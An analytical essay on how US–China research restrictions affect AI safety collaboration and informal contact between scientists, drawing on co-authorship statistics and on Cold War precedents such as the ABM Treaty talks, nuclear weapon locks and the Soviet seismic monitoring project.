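# Restrictions on Research Collaboration Between Countries: Effects on AI Safety and on Informal Contact Between Scientists

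## How researchers in rival countries work together, and why it bears on AI safety

Scientists in rival countries write papers together, study and work at each other's universities, share grants, meet at conferences and exchange private messages. Governments restrict such contact when they judge that it helps an opponent. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main restrictions are now between the United States and China. American rules limit visas, research funding and dealings with certain Chinese organisations, while the Chinese government limits travel by some of its experts.

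Those rules affect AI safety research, which is technical work on finding, measuring and preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of control. Most of the rules depend on who a partner is and where that person works, so they apply to joint safety projects as much as to any other AI project. Officials use the term "research security" for rules meant to stop a foreign government from stealing, diverting or steering publicly funded research. In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the Trump White House named the theft of American technology as a threat, but also wanted protection without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation".

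### What contact carries that a paper does not

A published paper describes the method that worked but usually omits the failed attempts, the settings the authors found by trial, and their sense of which results to trust. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and it passes mostly between people who work together. Co-authors trade drafts, code and data for months, and each sees how the other checks a result. Their papers also leave a public record, so nearly all statistics on collaboration count joint papers rather than visits or emails.

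People who study or work abroad take their know-how with them and keep their ties to old colleagues. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, compared AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with scientists of similar career length, output and citations who had not. After scientists moved from the United States to China, about 54% of their papers had a co-author in the United States, compared with 2.8% for similar scientists who had not moved. For moves from China to the United States, the figures were 42% and 1.5%. Over the ten years after a move, the rate of joint work fell from 57% to about 36% for scientists who went to China but rose from 45% to 51% for those who went to the United States. Much of the joint work therefore seems to depend on a fairly small group of migrants, and a rule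 that stops one person from moving may also prevent years of joint papers.

Funded projects add shared data and equipment, and written terms for using them. When the United States and China renewed their Science and Technology Agreement in December 2024, they added requirements on reciprocity and data security and a way to settle disputes, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over confrontation, also says a partnership between the two countries' earthquake agencies improved early-warning systems in both countries.

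At conferences, researchers get early reactions to their work and learn who is good at what. One of the largest AI conferences is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where Chinese scientists help run the peer review. Track II dialogues are organised talks between experts outside government from rival countries, and they deal more with risks and intentions than with methods. Officials also attend Track 1.5 talks, but in a private capacity.

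Contact can also end without a ban. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025) describes a physics professor in the United States, originally from China, who paid for local travel and lodging when giving a talk in Shanghai to avoid having to explain Chinese money to funders. The same professor no longer publishes with anyone who has a Chinese affiliation. Another scientist has stopped answering emails from China. These are examples of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful contact because they fear suspicion or later punishment. Interviews like these establish that the effect occurs, but not how often.

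### Fundamental research and the restricted-party lists

American policy has in principle kept ordinary university science free of such controls since September 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), applies to federally funded fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

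The administration was responding to the Soviet bloc's acquisition of American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union but judged that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it. The administration was also responding to a fear, which the White House (1985) described as widespread, that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could stifle the open exchange of basic science.

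Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. Under this policy, an agency cannot leave a project unclassified and then restrict how the researchers conduct or report it.

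The directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can limit unclassified research by passing a law, as it has done with most of the funding bans of recent years. Academics welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in it and in the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers. Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford University's guidance *Fundamental Research* (2021) treats fundamental research as free of "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The protection matters less for AI than for physics, because much of the work on the most capable models is done inside companies that do not publish it.

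Many restrictions operate through restricted-party lists, official lists of organisations with which the government limits or bans dealings. The lists differ a great deal in legal force:

- The Entity List belongs to the Commerce Department. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items or technology to an organisation on it. A listing does not by itself forbid a joint paper that rests on public information.
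- The SDN list (Specially Designated Nationals) belongs to the Treasury. Americans may have almost no dealings with anyone on it.
- The Section 1286 list is the Pentagon's list of foreign academic institutions that it links to "problematic activity". Congress tied research funding to it in the defence acts for 2025 and 2026, as the AAU, the Association of American Universities, records.
- The Section 1260H list, also the Pentagon's, names Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

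The Wolf Amendment of 2011 covers China as a whole rather than a list of institutions. It bars NASA, the American space agency, from spending its funds on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises the work or the FBI certifies that it poses no security risk.

In practice, institutions have begun to treat the different lists alike. University security officers check a grant applicant's contacts against several lists at once, and a match can lead an agency to ask the applicant to cut a tie before it pays. In July 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed an announcement by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American university science, that it would bar the use of its money for joint research with entities on US restricted-party lists. Under such a policy, a listing originally made for export control also determines who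 may work on a grant. Confusion between lists also led to the NeurIPS dispute of March 2026, in which the organisers announced a ban far wider than they said the law required and withdrew it four days later.

### How much US–China joint work there is in AI

In the most recent long-run study, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney and three co-authors (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, an index of scientific literature. They divide the period into four phases: a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, a peak of collaboration under political strain from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. They date the peak of collaboration between China and the United States to 2019, and Zhang told The Wire China that the share of joint Chinese and American papers had been falling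 in recent years.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had earlier also reported a slight fall in the number of joint papers after 2019. The computer scientist Ray Perrault said then that the cause was unclear and that the data might be lagging. Zhang's data run to 2025, which makes a lag a less likely explanation. The peak came between the start of the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2018 and the pandemic border closures of 2020, so its date alone does not identify a cause.

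The number of joint papers can rise while their share of all papers falls. Suppose two countries together publish 10,000 AI papers in one year, 1,000 of them joint, and 30,000 a decade later, 1,500 of them joint. The number of joint papers has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. The share also depends on which country's total is used. For 2022, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NCSES (2024), counted 42,524 AI articles from China and 12,642 from the United States. A thousand joint papers would equal about 8% of the American total and a little over 2% of the Chinese total.

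A different way round the problem is to ask how many joint papers one should expect. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, took almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and built a network of countries for each year, with the number of joint papers as the weight of each link. They then generated random networks that preserved, on average, each country's number of partners and its total of joint papers. The score for a pair of countries is

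z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation of the random networks.

A score above 2 means two countries have an unusually strong tie. The method adjusts for the size of each country's research output. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But the papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, compared with about 5% of Italy's.

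The number of US–China papers rose between 2000 and 2021, but it fell further below the number the model predicts. That gap was widening well before 2018, so the restrictions the US introduced that year cannot be its only cause. I would be wary of reading the gap as a measure of hostility, since Gallo and colleagues found a similar gap widening between most of the largest producers of AI research. Britain, Germany, Italy and France have no unusually strong ties with one another either.

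Across all the sciences, the absolute number of joint US–China papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute, which drew on NSF data. Joint papers between the United States and the European Union grew by 21% from 2017 to 2024, so Americans had not retreated from foreign partners in general. The institute also found that US–China work on "advanced neural network applications" had dropped by 54% over a decade. Part of that drop may reflect changing research interests, because joint work on topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by theme, fell by 51%. Even so, China was still the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to data up to 2024 from the company Digital Science, summarised in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

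The number of joint papers is not a measure of their quality. AlShebli and colleagues measured quality by citations in the first two years after publication, using a set of 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and classed American and Chinese papers as joint if a co-author worked in the other country. They then compared joint papers with others of the same year, team size and last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with a Chinese co-author received no more citations than their matches in the first decade, but significantly more in the last five years.

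The gain held up in several checks, including one that compared papers by the same last author and one that excluded citations from the home country. But matching cannot rule out that researchers save their best ideas for foreign partners, and citations measure attention, not safety. The data also end in 2021, before large language models became widely used, and under-represent work in Chinese.

### How contact could help safety, and how it could do harm

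None of these studies separates AI safety papers from other AI papers, so the claimed benefits and harms of contact between researchers have to be examined case by case.

Safety methods may spread through contact. A technique for finding dangerous behaviour in a model helps only those who know about it and can make it work. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had changed practice elsewhere in the industry. But companies can learn from published papers and downloadable models without meeting the people who made them. To show that contact matters for safety, one would need evidence that researchers learn something about safety from working together that they do not learn from reading.

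People also train through this contact, and some of them move abroad and later connect the two communities. The migration figures make this plausible for AI in general. Whether it is also true of AI safety depends on how many of the migrants work on safety and whether restrictions change where they go.

Joint research may also lead to shared tests and vocabulary. If two laboratories use different tests for the same danger, a reassuring result from one means little to the other. Gallo and colleagues recommend common rules and evaluations, and exemptions in research-security policy for early-stage work. However, their data do not test whether joint research produces common standards.

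Contact also helps researchers learn who the other side's experts are and what they intend. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that outsiders can count missiles but can hardly count algorithms or discern everything an algorithm can do. That makes knowing the people who build them more valuable. Observers disagree about Chinese developers' priorities. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental work, as less central to their thinking. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, points instead to the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, who have recently discussed AGI and safety evaluation in public. The two accounts may differ partly because of when they were written, but regular contact ought to help settle such a question.

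Sceptics doubt that both sides learn from working together. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in March 2024 that Chinese limits on outgoing information "may severely limit the benefits" of working with Chinese institutions, according to Physics Today. The House Select Committee on China makes the same objection about space research in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), arguing that those who say less cooperation means more misunderstanding assume the partner is transparent.

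Finally, a warning may spread faster between people who already know each other. The usual precedent is the genome of the new coronavirus, which Chinese scientists sequenced and made public in January 2020. Joint studies with Americans followed, and the Quincy Institute argues that they sped up vaccine development. Because the genome was available to everyone, the episode is better evidence for open publication than for private contact. To support the claim for AI, one would want a case in which a colleague called with a warning that no public notice had given.

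Lawful contact also risks leaking capabilities. The Select Committee found hundreds of papers acknowledging NASA support that appeared to involve bilateral work with Chinese institutions, some of them part of China's defence research system. It argues that such work passes on technical know-how that can serve military ends. Co-authorship proves contact but doesn't measure what a partner learned. Still, anyone who defends joint work because researchers share more than they publish has to accept that they can also share more that is harmful. The problem is most serious when safety work is dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes. For example, a researcher who learns to find a model's weaknesses also learns how to exploit them.

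Espionage is a separate matter because it involves theft or concealment. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled allegations that it had failed to disclose a professor's ties to the Chinese government on a NASA grant. The settlement did not establish that the professor had stolen anything. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who now works for a company that assesses such risks, estimated for Physics Today that 75–80% of US-funded researchers with foreign connections had failed to report something. He attributed most of this to paperwork and called 3–5% deliberate. His firm sells protection against the problem, so the estimate needs independent support. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) describes US government plans to vet grant proposals automatically and monitor funded projects continuously. To judge whether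 such measures justify discouraging contact between scientists, one would need to know what foreign partners have obtained beyond the published results and how much of it a narrower rule would have stopped.

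## Scientists' contacts during the Cold War

American and Soviet scientists stayed in touch through most of the Cold War. People who took part have credited these contacts with an arms treaty, progress in monitoring nuclear tests, and better security for Russian bomb material. Archives in both countries have since partly opened, so historians can often trace who suggested an idea to whom, and when. It is much harder to know what the two governments would have done without these contacts.

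### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The best-documented case concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Although these systems are defensive, a country that could stop most of its rival's missiles would probably prompt the rival to build more, because the rival could no longer count on striking back after an attack.

Scientists from both blocs had met since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits the conferences with a historic role as a forum but concludes that scientists needed a smaller one to affect policy. The idea of a separate American-Soviet study group came up at the 1960 conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the group's American side from 1962 to 1975.

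The group first met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the American committee's papers. Missile defence was already under discussion. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists argued in 1964 that anti-ballistic missile systems would fail against a determined adversary and set off a race between offence and defence, so they proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

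At a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, Doty began with what made deterrence stable. According to the confidential American record, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, he said each side needed forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, but neither should be able to disarm the other by striking first. He feared that new technology would undermine this stability. Each side planned cautiously against what the other might be doing, often overreacted, and so gave the other a reason to do the same.

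Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used his own government as the example. The United States was planning a thin anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system against a small nuclear power such as China. Soviet work on missile defence had made it hard for American opponents to argue against the system, and had also encouraged the United States to put several warheads on one missile. The Soviet side might well see those missiles as first-strike weapons.

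Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, explained why missile defence mattered more as arsenals shrank. He favoured a minimum deterrent and had once suggested 100 to 200 missiles a side. He thought each side would feel secure at that level even if it had badly misjudged the other's total, but that an ABM system would be extremely unsettling. For example, a hypothetical defence that could stop 100 missiles would hardly matter against a force of 1,000, but would remove two-thirds of the deterrent if the force were only 150.

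The Soviet participants questioned the American arguments. Aleksandr Shchukin, a specialist in radio engineering, asked whether the Americans were claiming that missile defence had led to multiple warheads, and said that if so he disagreed. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, replied that this was exactly what was happening in the United States. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why mobile land-based missiles worried the Americans, who had praised their own submarine missiles for being invulnerable. Rathjens answered that one could count submarines while they were being built, but mobile missiles were harder to see.

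Kubbig writes that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" on missile defence. The 1967 record suggests that the influence ran in both directions. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. He said Soviet proposals had always done this, but the Americans had not at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur. Wiesner conceded that in 1964 they were only beginning to assess what ABM systems would do. The Soviet hosts had also put "reducing" ABM systems and keeping them thin on the agenda before the Americans spoke, so any change in the Soviet scientists' views had started earlier.

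The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the men seated behind the ten Soviet delegates. They included a colonel-general of the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, and a KGB colonel attached to the Academy of Sciences. The American record described Shchukin as an academician at an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad, but he was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission.

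Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that Soviet delegates spoke under supervision. But because of that supervision, people who had a say over weapons heard the American argument, and Shchukin later served in the Soviet delegation at the official arms talks. A meeting of independent professors would have been freer but might have had less effect.

The American group also had ties to its government. It included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Officials from the State Department and the arms control agency had briefed the group on 5 December, and most of the specialists on the Soviet Union thought the best outcome would be to bring Moscow into official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). The scientists had heard that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had approved the invitation, but they admitted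 in a letter, also held by the National Security Archive, that they could not be sure how their channel connected to Soviet decision-makers. A National Security Council note (1967) called the Soviet acceptance "a sign of interest" that might also be "a fishing expedition" before official talks.

Official talks still took two years to begin. According to the State Department, President Johnson pressed for an arms agreement, but Soviet leaders tied it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 came on the eve of an announcement. The Soviet scientists had taken a similar position in Moscow. Kapitsa called Vietnam a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the war threatened a military confrontation. They may have believed this, but informal contact did nothing to soften the official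 Soviet position on this point.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, writes that the turning point came in May 1971, when the two governments agreed to focus on a permanent treaty limiting missile defence while also working on some limits for offensive weapons. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two small ABM sites.

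The political scientist Emanuel Adler traces the treaty to the United States. In his account, American arms control experts developed the idea, their government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through scientists' meetings. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to contacts across the border and to how the Soviet state worked. Power in Moscow was so concentrated that most outsiders could not reach anyone with influence over policy, but an insider with access to the top could change it quickly. That would explain why a vice-president of the Soviet Academy such as Millionshchikov was more useful to the Americans than a large number of sympathetic physicists without such access.

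The main objection is that both governments had reasons of their own. In the United States, the Senate came within one vote of blocking the Safeguard ABM system in August 1969. Soviet leaders had cause to fear a race in a technology where the Americans might pull ahead. They had also heard the argument about stability officially, from Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who put it to Kosygin at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it. An analysis in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* expresses doubt that the two sides ever shared an approach, describing the American approach to SALT as mainly technical and the Soviet one as mainly political.

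Much of the testimony for the scientists' influence comes from the scientists themselves. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to colleagues in the United States in the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted a new missile defence. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet ones of the case against such defences in the late 1960s. The letter is good evidence that the argument had a lasting effect, but its signatories also wanted American help in opposing the new programme. Recollections can also be wrong about simple facts. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), the co-founder of Pugwash said Millionshchikov died in 1982, when he had died in 1973.

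The records show that scientists supplied an argument, repeated it over several years and delivered it to people close to those in power, but not that the treaty would have failed without the scientists. The most likely effect of these contacts is that Soviet negotiators already understood the American case when official bargaining began, which may have saved time.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. It protects against a rogue officer, a thief, or an ally that seizes a weapon on its territory. Kennedy's government ordered PALs for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962 and gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. By August 1963, officials were considering one for the Minuteman, an intercontinental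 missile.

Permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, offer perhaps the closest historical match to sharing AI safety methods with a rival. A Soviet lock would have protected Americans from an unauthorised Soviet launch, so the United States had a selfish reason to help, but it told the Soviets only a limited amount. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American work on PALs in general terms at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. His remarks were enough to make the idea public and to signal that the United States took the danger seriously.

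The engineering of the locks stayed secret. Anyone who knows exactly how a lock works is closer to defeating it. A lock also has to sit deep inside a weapon to be hard to bypass, so its details reveal something about the weapon. American law treats nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it, nearly the opposite of the rule NSDD-189 later set for fundamental research.

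In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when states share nuclear weapons safety technology with rivals. He argues that this depends on the kind of technology as well as the politics. A government can share a simple idea in a speech or a document. To share a complex safety system, it must reveal more about its own weapons and pass on tacit knowledge of how to fit the system into the recipient's. Both require experts who have worked together long enough to trust each other.

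The Moscow meeting of 1967 illustrates how little the two sides trusted each other in the 1960s. Wiesner, one of the American delegates, had written a secret memorandum on permissive action links (PALs) in May 1963, but neither side put them on its agenda.

It is uncertain whether the American disclosure changed Soviet practice. The Soviet Union did develop its own means of blocking unauthorised launches, but the Communist Party was determined to keep control of the weapons and had reason to want this without McNaughton's speech. The speech may have given Soviet engineers the idea, or only encouraged a project they would have started anyway. The episode supports the claim that a government can announce a protective method without revealing how to build it, but leaves open whether an announcement alone makes the rival safer.

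### The suspension of 1980

Besides these arms control meetings, ordinary researchers travelled on an exchange programme that the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began in 1959. According to Physics Today, it was the first, largest and longest-running academic exchange between a Western and an Eastern country. The American academy cut off part of it in 1980.

The Soviet government invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the next month banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov from Moscow to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Philip Handler, the American academy's president, called the treatment of Sakharov "an act of deliberate bad will", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific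 Dissent* reported that 29 physicists at Harvard and 56 at MIT sent the Soviet Academy a telegram warning that exchanges would suffer if the banishment stood.

The academy's council then voted to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The first event affected was a conference on how laser beams interact with matter, according to *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, a news report in the journal *Nature*. The suspension did not cover individual research visits.

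If the suspension was meant to free Sakharov, it failed. Nothing changed for him in the six months the academy had set, and he stayed in Gorky until December 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before, let him return. Gorbachev's wider reforms could explain the release just as well as pressure from years of protest.

The suspension's effect on science is hard to isolate. Physics Today reported in 1980 that a steady flow of exchanges had shrunk to "a slow trickle", but even before Sakharov's exile, the State Department had deferred high-level exchanges because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Exchanges between the academies also fell 70%, from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) attributes this decline to budget cuts at the National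 Science Foundation, which paid for the exchanges. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the suspension's effect.

The American academy continued to seek talks about weapons, and at meetings in Moscow in June 1980 and in the United States in August it proposed regular discussions of international security and disarmament. The Soviet Academy had to ask permission to receive the resulting delegation. On 16 December five secretaries of the Communist Party's Central Committee voted in favour, according to documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The need for permission is clear evidence that the Soviet authorities controlled the channel, and the vote means that the party leadership wanted it at a time when relations were very bad.

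The academies later signed a two-year agreement, followed by a five-year one in January 1988. *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*, in The Scientist, reported that American officials hoped the new agreement would produce more than the nearly identical old one, partly because the Soviet side promised a more relaxed policy towards refuseniks, citizens it had refused permission to emigrate. Herbert Abrams still described making exchanges conditional on human rights as one of the major controversies among scientists. Supporters of the condition had a serious point, since continuing an exchange as normal can suggest that a government can persecute a colleague without consequences. But there is no sign in the 1980 case that withdrawing contact protected the persecuted scientist.

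### Seismometers at the Soviet test site

A ban on nuclear tests depends on the ability to detect violations. Underground explosions and earthquakes both produce seismic waves, which weaken with distance, so a distant instrument may miss a small explosion or fail to distinguish it from an earthquake. Stations close to a test site detect weaker events and more of the high-frequency waves that help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. But the Soviet Union had resisted foreign instruments on its territory for decades.

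Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who advised Gorbachev, told von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already pressing for seismic stations around both Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov and von Hippel called a meeting in Moscow in May 1986, and on 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed on three stations around each country's main test site.

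According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to demonstrate that verification need not hold up a test ban, and to improve estimates of how powerful Soviet tests were under the existing limit of 150 kilotons. Those estimates had been disputed because the rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so from far away a Soviet test could look bigger than an American test of the same size.

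*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that researchers from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado installed the first station on 9 July 1986, six weeks after the agreement. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions nearby to check how sensitive the stations were.

In July 1986 Velikhov called the project non-governmental and said the Soviet authorities had allowed their scientists to work with the Americans independently, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a press report from the time on Papers Past. But the Soviet leadership handled the project as state business. It endorsed the project on the basis of a 25 June memorandum from senior officials, including Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov, told the Foreign Ministry to inform the Americans, and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. Sokolov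 had been an observer at the 1967 Moscow meeting on missile defence.

The Soviet government also controlled what the stations could record. It had stopped testing in 1985, and by July 1986 it had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if tests resumed. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow might not want precise measurements of its explosions, but said the mission did not depend on those measurements. One American involved told the newspaper in *UC San Diego Seismologists* that he strongly suspected the Soviets' reasons were not only scientific. One obvious reason was that Gorbachev wanted the United States to join his moratorium, and the stations let him answer the standard American objection that nobody could verify a ban.

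The scientists still contributed by having a plan, instruments and people ready when a political opening came. As a private group, they could also accept an offer that the Reagan administration, which opposed a ban, would not have taken up. The Los Angeles Times noted in *It's Encouraging* that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The timing suggests that the project may have helped bring about that agreement, though officials may already have been moving toward it.

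In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and in 1990 they agreed on detailed verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a real cause of mistrust and a "pretext for delay". This helps explain why the project had a limited effect, since better instruments can resolve real doubts but can't persuade a government that wants to keep testing. Countries did not conclude a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

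A follow-up project ran into the same difficulty. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over cruise missiles on ships because the United States said it was impossible to check whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead. Scientists from both countries calculated that radiation would reveal a warhead, and Velikhov borrowed a real warhead for a joint demonstration (American Physical Society, 1996). Even so, when the governments signed the START I treaty in 1991, they covered these missiles in separate declarations, without radiation inspections.

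### Laboratory to laboratory

American and Russian nuclear weapons designers began to work together in the 1990s. In February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of two Russian weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. The American directors then travelled to Sarov and Snezhinsk, cities that had long been secret. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos, recalls in *Nuclear cooperation essential*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, that both governments approved the visits and that more than two decades of cooperation followed.

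After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments worried less about a deliberate Russian attack than about Russia losing track of its nuclear weapons and material. Hecker (2017), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, counts tens of thousands of weapons, more than a million kilograms of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium from which bombs are made) and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers across the former Soviet states.

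The laboratories started with joint experiments in basic physics, which exposed few secrets and let each side judge the other's competence, then moved to guarding and accounting for nuclear material. A Russian laboratory could hardly let Americans advise on its storerooms without exposing weaknesses, so its staff had to trust the visitors first. This sequence is the clearest support for Ding's argument that complex safety work depends on long contact between experts.

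Both reviews of *Doomed to Cooperate*, the book Hecker edited on the subject, give the scientists much of the credit. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* adds that policymakers "put their jobs on the line" to make the work possible. The Physics Today review, also titled *Doomed to Cooperate*, calls the book a true story of scientists and engineers working together to save the world, though it acknowledges that this is a slight overstatement. Better fences, locks and inventories can be inspected, but the larger claim that the work prevented a catastrophe is hard to verify because it concerns something that did not happen, and the book's contributors took part in the events they describe.

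State interests mattered more in this case than scientists sometimes acknowledge in their accounts. In November 1991, before the laboratory directors met, Congress had voted money to secure Soviet weapons, and the nearly bankrupt Russian weapons complex needed foreign funds. Governments provided the purpose and the budget, but American officials needed scientists to find out which Russian buildings needed attention and to persuade the people inside to open them.

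Earlier contacts may also have helped. In Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), the interviewer presents Cochran's projects with Soviet scientists as an important basis for the later agreement under which the United States bought uranium from Russian weapons for reactor fuel. That deal eliminated 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The link is plausible, but the Soviet Union collapsed between the seismometer work and the uranium purchase, and an interview alone is not enough to separate the effect of the projects from that of the collapse.

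### After February 2022

Most of this cooperation had ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Relations soured after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and late that year Russia told the United States that it would stop most joint work on nuclear security. The governments closed the programme despite two decades of personal trust between the scientists.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke many of the civilian ties. MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow that it had helped found. In June 2022 the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with institutions linked to the Russian government. It let existing projects finish but planned no new ones in the affected fields. The policy applied to institutions, so individual scientists could still stay in contact, though messages between colleagues leave little public record.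 The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes relations among the major nuclear powers as increasingly hostile.

In 1980, the American academy suspended workshops for a fixed period over one man's treatment, and the parties could resume them without embarrassment. The 2022 measures against Russia responded to a war and had no end date. Channels closed indefinitely are harder to reopen, because the young researchers who would have taken over the contacts never meet their counterparts.

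Contact with China on nuclear security has survived somewhat better. NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that rivalry between China and the United States has derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially on 28–29 July 2026, at a training centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

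### Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI, and where it breaks

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds best for the motive to cooperate. A country gains when its rival's dangerous systems are less likely to fail or fall into the wrong hands, whether they are warheads or AI models. The missile defence talks also have a parallel in AI. Doty feared that each side would plan for the worst because it could not see what the other was doing, and two governments racing to build advanced AI could make the same mistake. In both fields, it helps if some people already know the other side's experts before a crisis.

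The comparison between Cold War science and AI holds less well for the people involved. The laboratory directors of 1992 worked for institutions that their governments funded and controlled. Once both governments had agreed, the visits could begin within weeks. Private companies, by contrast, build most of the leading AI systems. A company may refuse to show its methods to a foreign rival for commercial reasons even if its government approves, or may want to talk when its government objects. An academician such as Millionshchikov, who was a leading scientist and also had access to the Soviet leadership, has no exact equivalent among company researchers.

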